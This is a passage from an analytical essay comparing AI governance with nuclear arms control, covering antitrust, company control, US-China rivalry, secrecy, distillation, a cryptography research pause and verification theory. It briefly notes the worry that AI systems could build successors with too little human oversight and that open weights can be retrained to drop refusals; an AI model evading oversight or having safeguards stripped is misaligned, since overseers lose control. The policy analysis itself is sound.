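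There is a good reason for the rule. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. They too had agreed to hold back a technology, and the public breathed more polluted air as a result.

Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own way of organising safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the same few companies would gain from less competition whether or not the world became safer, but the legal risk may still be real. A slowdown requires companies to delay products, and an agreement to do that would probably get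 less lenient treatment than joint safety standards.

The companies have some ways around the problem. Each can announce its own limits, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, though announcements made after private talks might still look like an agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used that provision for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. That defence would not bind other countries' authorities, however. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

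American law also lets competitors lobby together for a rule that they could not safely agree on among themselves. If Congress imposed a limit on every developer, companies could obey it without raising an antitrust problem. Antitrust law is therefore much more of an obstacle to private agreements than to a treaty, and it gives companies that want a slowdown another reason to go to the government. This question could not arise in 1946, because the government had no competitors to make an agreement with.

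### Investors and control of Anthropic

Investors may be another reason companies cannot hold back. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone stopping where they are. Karpf adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

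Shareholders will have very little formal power to make Anthropic speed up. Fortune described the control structure in October 2026, after the company filed its prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their own company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

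This structure should keep shareholders from overturning a decision to slow down, but it protects the company less against a shortage of money. A company with half a trillion dollars of computing commitments has to keep raising or earning cash, and investors who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Employees who own stock would also lose money if the share price fell. The other leading developers are in a somewhat similar position. A foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company. Ordinary shareholders could not easily remove the management of any of the three for being too cautious, so the pressure not to slow down comes mostly through customers and financing.

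This arrangement could help a government negotiating a treaty, because a few people could commit Anthropic to a limit even if most of its investors objected. But the same people could later withdraw that commitment, and neither the Trust nor the founders have any obligation to a foreign state.

### The company race and the superpower race

Ferguson argues that there are two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of American companies and one between the United States and China, and that each intensifies the other. He compares the companies to the Mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new and unregulated market. He thinks they would have less need to behave this way if the superpowers competed less fiercely. In turn, each powerful new model alarms Beijing. Mythos, for example, could find weaknesses that had gone unnoticed for decades in widely used software, and China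 had no equivalent. Ferguson worries that China might act against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, before China's own position gets worse.

The dates suggest that the commercial race and the race between the United States and China can each run without the other. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race. Google's managers then declared a "code red" because of OpenAI, when no Chinese company had a comparable product. In the worked example, too, the three American companies press on before any foreign company enters, so better relations between Washington and Beijing would not by themselves stop them.

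Events in August and September 2026 do not support the idea that relations with China set the companies' pace. OpenAI's pause in August followed an accident and came before any dialogue on AI between the two governments. They held their first in September, according to Roytburg, and the American side proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Days later, Trump and the six companies signed the accord under which the companies were to press ahead. However, a single round of talks is a very mild détente, and a few weeks is little time for any effect to show.

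There is better evidence for a political link. In May Trump called off the signing of the order on pre-release review, citing the American lead over China. Elliot Leavy makes a similar case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). As long as presidents accept this argument, the race with China prevents the domestic law that could end the race between companies. The argument is weaker if Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models, because a slowdown would then leave them less to copy.

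Ferguson proposes a binding agreement among all the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He doesn't explain how it would survive an antitrust suit. It would also leave the companies free to use stronger models internally, where Amodei and Kaplan's main worry is that AI systems will build their own successors with too little human oversight. Withholding a model from the public can also be a competitive move. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos, with $100 million in credits to use it, and Ferguson regards this as a threat to Anthropic's rivals disguised as a precaution.

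Ferguson proposes arms control for the superpowers, and he thinks China should want it now because it is behind and vulnerable. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, but it chose to catch up first, as Ferguson acknowledges it did again before the missile talks of the 1970s. China might choose differently if it could not catch up quickly, which depends largely on chips. In his November essay, Amodei wants the United States to pursue an agreement with China while keeping its export controls, which would limit how much Chinese companies could gain while American ones held back. But Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests at the September summit. One of the things China most wants in exchange for cooperating is therefore a loosening of the controls that would make it safer for American companies to hold back.

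## Secrecy, publication and the sale of access

Chips are useful in bargaining because their maker can refuse to ship them. Knowledge is harder to trade because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay for it afterwards. A government that wants to exchange a technological lead for an international regime has this problem with every part of the lead that consists of knowledge. It also has to keep that knowledge from spreading during the talks. The United States tried for decades to keep knowledge of the atomic bomb secret, with mixed results, even though it could imprison people for revealing it.

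### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried to keep atomic secrets before any government did. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more reactions. After chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, Szilard, by then in New York, realised that uranium might sustain such a reaction. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

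Under the plan described in Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), authors would have kept sending papers to journals, which would have recorded the dates to protect each author's claim to be first but delayed printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would have exchanged manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!", but later agreed to follow the majority. By early April 1939, Niels Bohr, two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington had promised to cooperate.

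Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. Joliot believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. He also needed to be first to raise money for reactors, and he expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already published the same result. On 7 April he and his colleagues sent *Nature* an estimate that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons, easily enough for a chain reaction. The Columbia group then gave up on secrecy and published its own papers. After the French estimate appeared on 22 April, scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments.

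Szilard argued that Joliot would eventually have to stop publishing if the Americans kept withholding their results, because they could read his work without revealing theirs. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Companies considering holding back alone face much the same disagreement today.

The war did more than Szilard to stop publication. British, French and German scientists withheld fission research after September 1939, but American journals kept printing it. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, and in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

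Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, arranged the censorship of American fission papers through the National Research Council. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* dates his proposal to April, and Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and circulated the rest among a few researchers. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates. Within weeks, and well over a year before the United States entered the war, the committee had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without any official taking part.

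The most valuable result the physicists withheld was probably Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That may be too strong, because another German physicist traced the mistake to impurities in the graphite, and the German army apparently thought purer graphite would cost too much.

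In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, Katja Grace found that Szilard's secret patent on the chain reaction achieved nothing, but that he got many sensitive results withheld and encouraged others to withhold more (summarised in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). She thinks he probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference, because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons.

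### What the Army published and what the spies took

General Groves expected his scientists to disperse after the war and talk. He therefore commissioned a public account of the project, so that scientists could discuss what it contained and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed the key secrets it omitted (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). This account, the Smyth Report, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered reactors, the separation of uranium and the production of plutonium, but left out implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates.

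The first version also had a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The censors cut the sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers later compared the two line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important.

Ord thinks the Smyth report was of little use to the Soviet programme except to confirm what its spies had sent. It may have been more useful than that, because Soviet intelligence let only a few scientists see the stolen documents, whereas anyone on the project could read the published report.

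By one Soviet estimate, the spies sent 10,000 typewritten pages in all. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant, gave Moscow a summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb, at about the time American scientists received it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons for the failure of American security: most of the spies acted from conviction, several agencies divided the work of catching them, and the project needed talent too badly to be selective in hiring.

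Ord reports the common estimate that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. If that is right, the spies shortened an American lead of five or six years to four. They could send designs, but not uranium or factories, and obtaining the uranium and building the factories took much of the remaining time. The United States therefore still had something to bargain with in 1946, even after losing so many of its secrets.

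Perhaps the most valuable secret was that a bomb would work. A government that paid for a programme without knowing this risked spending a fortune on nothing. Hiroshima removed the doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its effort. Secrecy also gave information away. When the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals, Soviet scientists concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was not secret.

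Ord thinks that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas to rivals within two months to two years, so it can't count on using a lead to do its safety research at the end. He accepts that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, such as a supply of idealistic communists in the right jobs, but guesses that spying will stay effective. His pessimism and Grace's more favourable view are fairly easy to reconcile, because Szilard was withholding single results from people who didn't yet know what to look for, while Groves was trying to protect a project of more than 100,000 people from a government that knew what to look for.

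### Secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material to generate power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission had decided that publication would do no harm. Unlike other government secrets, which an official has to classify, Restricted Data was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person did not work for any government and had never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

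Companies could not build and sell reactors without knowing how they worked, so in the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission released large amounts of information on civilian reactors, while keeping weapons design secret.

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and said he had worked out the design from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government replied that this made no difference because the information was born secret. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March. He recognised that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but thought that wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war.

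During the case, a researcher found a detailed government report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much the same information, written by a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article came out in the November issue. No higher court has decided whether the government can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

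Congress could write a secrecy rule for AI like the one for nuclear weapons, but it would have to cover work that thousands of people do every day at companies and universities, and it would have no force in China. The nuclear rule was easier to apply because almost everyone who knew how to make a bomb had learned how in a government programme. When the government tried to apply the rule to an outsider, the attempt failed within six months.

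### How an AI lead spreads

A research paper passes on an idea, usually with enough evidence to persuade others that it works. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But a paper does not contain the trained model, the data or the many small engineering decisions behind a large training run, and using it at the frontier takes a great many chips. Readers may also miss a paper's importance. Ord notes that the wartime programmes that most needed the published results on graphite and neptunium seem not to have noticed them. Soviet scientists found the American neptunium paper three years late, after spies had told them about plutonium.

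The leading AI companies now publish much less about their best models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the hardware, and cited competition as one reason. But a product can show rivals that something is possible without explaining how. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that did better on hard problems by reasoning at length before it answered. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning, partly to protect its advantage. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. Outsiders can't tell how much DeepSeek had worked out before o1, but after its release the company at least knew that the effort could succeed, as Stalin did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

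Employees who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a long training run stable, though this knowledge goes out of date within months. California, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Departing staff may not lawfully take code, documents or weights, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files on the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. But the law does not treat ordinary know-how about AI as secret from the moment it is created, so mostly only employment contracts and trade secret law restrain what a researcher tells a new employer.

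*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A rival can buy access to a leading model like any other customer, send it a very large number of questions, and train its own model to produce similar answers. Companies also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They can see the probability that the larger model assigned to every possible next word, whereas a customer usually sees only the word it produced. That word contains much less information, so a rival needs more examples.

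Distillation transfers a model's behaviour, mainly in the subjects the questions covered, but not its weights, training methods or computing power. The rival also needs a fairly capable model to start with. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks the examples did not cover.

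The method works much better when the examples include the reasoning behind each answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own reasoning model, to make much smaller models far better at mathematics. Companies therefore have a reason to hide their models' reasoning from customers, although hiding it makes the answers harder to check.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company can close such accounts when it finds them, but a careful copier's activity looks much like a large customer's. The nuclear industry never had this problem, because buying electricity from a reactor did not teach anyone how to enrich uranium. When an AI company sells access to its model, it also gives competitors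 a way to reduce its lead, and it cannot end that access completely without giving up its revenue.

Publishing a model's weights passes on more than any other way of releasing it. Anyone with suitable computers can use the model's full abilities and retrain it to stop refusing to help with dangerous tasks. Recipients usually do not get the training data, and they do not get the experience needed to build the next model. The largest open-weight models need several expensive servers to run, which most individuals cannot afford but governments can.

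The best open-weight models are Chinese. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, mentions an estimate that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. The estimate probably compares released models. If so, it shows roughly how soon people can download what they now have to pay for, but it is weak evidence of how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

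A three-month lead gives the United States little to bargain with. In the 1950s a country that rejected American conditions on reactors and enriched uranium had few other suppliers. Today a country can refuse American conditions on AI, download a Chinese model and run it on whatever chips it has. The United States can withhold only newer chips and the advantage its best models have over the Chinese one.

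The difference may still be worth a lot to some buyers. Three months' warning of the flaws in a country's banking software could prevent a disaster, and American companies can keep offering that warning with each new model as long as their models keep improving. In 1946 Baruch could offer to hand over finished plants, but a government offering early access to AI models would be offering a continuing service, which it can promise only if the companies stay ahead and keep cooperating.

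### Access on a company's terms

AI companies withhold some capabilities from general sale. Anthropic let more than 50 organisations use Mythos through Project Glasswing, a scheme to find and repair flaws in important software. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase were among the first. Participants could put questions to the model, but Anthropic kept the weights and could end anyone's access. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and planned to sell it widely but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

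Glasswing resembled a small export control system, with approved recipients and an approved purpose, except that a company chose the recipients. Anthropic had reason to consider which organisations maintained software that many other people depended on, whereas a diplomat might have considered which countries to include and what they should give in return.

This kind of access avoids part of Arrow's problem, because a foreign government could try a model and see what it was worth without being able to keep it. A treaty could promise early access to the best defensive tools to countries that accepted inspection, much as the United States once promised such countries enriched uranium. But a company that restricts a model controls access only until a competitor builds something as good, which may have taken less than two months with Mythos. The competitor can then offer access on different terms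 or without any.

### The cryptography pause

In one field, cryptography, the US government has tried to stop the results from spreading. As recently as July 2026, AI companies were publishing new attacks on encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

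The next discoveries were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the public was in no immediate danger and the newest standards, which use different mathematics, did not have these weaknesses. They restricted access to the findings and published neither their methods nor the exact dates of the discoveries.

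The companies did not mention the pause the NSA had reportedly requested. But Reuters reported the next day, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused such research at the agency's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had more or less stopped in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less certain that every company had complied, and reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

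The NSA is considering going further and, according to the Reuters report, has shown the companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

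If the reports are right, three competitors stopped a line of research because an agency asked them to, without any penalty or new law. That is better than one would expect given their incentives to compete. But the companies probably gave up little revenue, since customers do not pay them to break codes. Agreeing to stop training new models would cost them much more.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, objects to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She favours careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, apparently while observing the pause. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly objects that nobody can monopolise mathematics and that foreign AI companies will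 carry on without limits (杨, citing the same Reuters story). By then Anthropic had paused for nearly two months, most of the estimated 90-day gap between American and Chinese models. Some foreign cryptographers working on these problems might lose the right to see their own results.

In 1940, too, people who had made a dangerous discovery agreed to keep quiet because they feared that a hostile state would use it. But Breit's committee could cover almost the whole American field, because nearly all important physics papers went through one editor's office. The war had also stopped laboratories in Britain, France and Germany from publishing. The NSA has reached three companies, and Chinese developers have no reason to do as it asks.

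In 1940, silence about graphite misled British scientists as well as German ones, but it put nobody in danger, because the people who needed protection did not need to know the secret. In 2026, banks, hospitals and governments had to learn that their encryption was weak in order to replace it. The NSA and the companies therefore did something close to what Groves did with the Smyth report. They announced that the weaknesses existed, told people how to protect themselves and withheld the method. Every foreign code-breaking agency also learned from the announcement that the search was worth the money.

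### What outsiders can see

The leaks and sales that weaken an AI leader's bargaining position also keep other people informed, whereas American officials in the 1940s lacked information about their own side. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can severely damage both an organisation's own deliberations and the trust needed for cooperation. In one example from *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, Truman and his senior officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know how many bombs the United States had as the stockpile grew, and they seriously considered relatively few forms of arms control. Truman was shocked to learn how few usable bombs there were when Lilienthal briefed him in April 1947. Baruch had negotiated over that arsenal the previous year, when Truman apparently did not know its size.

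Today a senator can find out what a leading AI model can do by opening an account and trying it. Chinese analysts can do the same with a little more effort, although American companies do not officially serve China. Americans can also download Chinese models and examine how they work. Nothing comparable was possible in 1946, when the Soviet Union's main bargaining asset was how little the Americans knew about the country.

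Information of this kind can prevent expensive mistakes. In the late 1950s American analysts, working from few facts, predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. After satellites photographed the launch sites, the analysts cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers, but by then the supposed missile gap had helped to justify a large American build-up. Openness can also cause alarm, as it did when Anthropic described what Mythos could do. A government that learns it is badly behind may feel more threatened than one that has to guess.

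Openness also helps only if public products are a fair guide to what the companies have, and they no longer are. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were not for sale, and because the companies withheld the dates, a foreign analyst cannot work out how far ahead of the public models they were. A constant gap would do little harm, because the analyst could allow for it, but a gap that widened without outsiders noticing would be dangerous. This could happen, for instance, if a company used its best model to build the next one and saw no reason to release either.

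Government secrecy makes this worse. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June has more force than its wording suggests. That should reassure people who worry about reckless releases, but it will not reassure the Chinese government, because the NSA is also America's main code-breaking agency. Nobody outside can tell whether the agency is holding a model back for safety or keeping it to use.

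Companies could share some of this information with outsiders without giving away the technology. California already requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, although these summaries are not public. A company could also announce when it finished training a model and how well the model scored on agreed tests, without releasing it or explaining how it was made. Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, is a small step in that direction. A foreign government would still have to trust that the company had listed every model.

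## General-purpose technology and the inspection of private industry

If a foreign government did not trust a company's list of its models, the surest way to check it would be to send inspectors into the company's offices and computing centres. The inspectors might see trade secrets, and military secrets too if the armed forces used the same models. States have faced this problem before, and found workable solutions for nuclear plants and chemical factories but not for pharmaceutical laboratories.

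### Weapons, dual-use technology and general-purpose technology

A weapon is something people make to injure others or destroy property, such as a shell filled with nerve gas. A *dual-use technology* has both civilian and military uses. For example, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or computing, spreads through most of the economy. Armies also need electricity and computers, so general-purpose technologies are nearly always dual-use. But many dual-use technologies are far from general-purpose, such as uranium centrifuges, which have little use outside the nuclear industry.

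How widely a technology is used affects what a treaty can do. States can ban nerve gas shells without giving up any civilian use. They cannot ban uranium enrichment without cutting off the fuel for most power reactors, but there are few enough enrichment plants for inspectors to visit them all. Nobody could inspect every use of electricity, and no government seriously proposes limiting it to keep it out of arms factories.

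AI spans these categories. The targeting software in an attack drone is part of a weapon, a model that designs proteins is dual-use, and large language models are becoming a general-purpose technology. People who compare AI with the atomic bomb are therefore comparing a whole field of technology with a single weapon. The nuclear industry, with its reactors and fuel plants, is a fairer comparison, though it is still much narrower than AI.

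### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), argue that "dual-use" is too crude a label to explain much, because almost every technology is dual-use to some degree and states have still managed to limit many of them. They propose two measures instead.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, are developed differently and are deployed in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely a country's economy and armed forces use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to become highly integrated.

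When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat without hiding its activity, so its rivals need either excellent intelligence or on-site inspectors. When integration is high, inspectors learn much more than they came to check. An inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian drone factory might learn about the power systems of commercial drones and the country's capacity to build military drones of every kind.

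Agreement is most likely on technologies that have few uses and whose military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart. Long-range missiles are the main example, but only from about 1970. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors at both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. Over the next few years, both countries moved missiles into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits in 1972.

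Warships are easy to recognise, but ships have many uses. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, and each government counted the others' battleships for itself. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, so inspectors have to go inside the plants. But because nuclear technology has few uses, they learn very little there about the country's tanks or aircraft.

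Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining combination, low distinguishability and high integration, a "dead zone". Verifying an agreement would take intrusive inspections, which would reveal too much. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers tried to limit in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American space systems.

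The two researchers tested their theory on 24 military technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some of the technologies changed over time. They judged that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This result is suspiciously good, and they judged both what each technology was like and whether the outcome fitted the theory.

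### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) sets out much of the underlying logic in a mathematical model in which one state might arm in secret and another wants to stop it. An agreement must meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough that the first state would not gain by cheating. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

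In an example with invented numbers, a secret weapons programme costs a state 1 a year and has a one-in-five chance of succeeding within the year. Success would leave the state 30 better off than if the agreement collapsed. The expected gain from a year of cheating is a fifth of 30, minus the cost of 1, which comes to 5. The state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth 10, if the other side detects the programme or if the programme succeeds and becomes public. If monitors detect an unfinished programme with probability *p*, the chance of losing those benefits is 0.2 + 0.8*p*. Cheating no longer benefits the state once the expected loss, 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*), reaches 5, so *p* has to be at least 37.5%.

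If satellites and spies would detect cheating only 20% of the time, the state has to let inspectors in, because an agreement needs a detection rate of at least 37.5%. If inspections thorough enough to detect cheating more than 60% of the time would also show the other side how to win a war easily, an agreement is possible at any rate between 37.5% and 60%. That range shrinks when military secrets are in the same buildings as the banned activity, because inspections become dangerous at a lower detection rate. Inspectors also have to see more of the country to reach 37.5% if the banned activity looks like civilian work. If inspections become dangerous before they reach 37.5%, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. In the model, a state with no other secrets to protect could always reach an agreement, because it could let inspectors go anywhere.

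Iraq in the 1990s fits the model well. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, especially of presidential palaces and the security service that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

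The years between the world wars are a closer parallel to AI than the secret atomic programme is, because civilian industry made arms control difficult. The great powers limited battleships but not military aircraft, since factories that made airliners could switch to making bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian aircraft industry ended and military use began.

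Better inspection methods can sometimes verify compliance without exposing industrial secrets. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same freedom in American factories. They settled for much narrower access and designed a sensor for the gates of a Soviet missile plant. It could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

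Vaynman's two articles explain the 1972 missile limits differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe say that satellites mattered little and that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. For AI, the first explanation suggests waiting for better monitoring, while the second suggests changing how countries build and deploy the technology.

Private ownership can ease this trade-off. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to carry less risk where civilian companies own the sites and have no role in security, because there are fewer military secrets to find. On that reasoning, a commercial computing centre today should be easier to inspect than Oak Ridge would have been in 1946. But the advantage shrinks as companies take on military work. If a company served the Pentagon and the public from the same building, inspections would expose both military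 and civilian secrets.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological technology and AI

The table shows where Vaynman and Volpe place four technologies. For AI, they are predicting how far integration will go.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration in armed forces | Integration in civilian economy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, since 1945 | Low | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
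| Chemical, since 1850 | Low | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, since 1953 | Low | Low | High | Treaty without inspections |
| AI | Low | Becoming high | Becoming high | No arms control treaty |

Chemical and biological technology have the same ratings but different outcomes, so the ratings cannot explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe group chemical technology with nuclear technology and put biological technology in the dead zone, for reasons related to industry's attitudes.

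They also put AI in the dead zone, in 2023 and in a chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). There they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to the large models that underlie many products. Inspectors would probably need to see the algorithms, the training data and how a country uses its models, which could expose military secrets and valuable commercial ones.

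The prediction is plausible, but AI was not among the 24 technologies used to test it. The study deliberately left out enabling technologies, such as electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers, because states had never seriously considered limiting them and had little reason to. The closest thing to a general-purpose technology in the sample is probably the motor vehicle. The test therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if states badly wanted to limit a general-purpose technology.

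### Trade secrets at nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors were the first to deal with companies' secrets on a large scale. Vaynman and Volpe found in American diplomatic records that West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. The officials did not mention any military secret that inspectors might learn. They also saw an advantage in inspections, because Moscow could see that West Germany was not building a bomb.

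West German manufacturers also complained that the proposed treaty would not require inspections of their American competitors, because the United States already had nuclear weapons. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants too.

The standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971, has several clauses to protect industry. The agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and should ask for only the minimum information it needs. A government can keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, where inspectors may examine them but not take them away. Routine inspections concentrate on "strategic points", where measuring the flow of material is enough to account for it.

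Centrifuge plants were the hardest to inspect, because the machines' designs were commercial secrets that could also help others make bomb material. In the early 1980s the countries that had or planned such plants worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year, to check that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for additional agreements that gave inspectors wider access. Governments could restrict what inspectors saw to protect commercial secrets, provided the agency could still reach a credible conclusion.

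Both compromises relied on inspectors accounting for a physical material. They could measure the uranium entering and leaving a plant without learning how to build a centrifuge. Inspectors have no equally simple way to measure what an AI model can do.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

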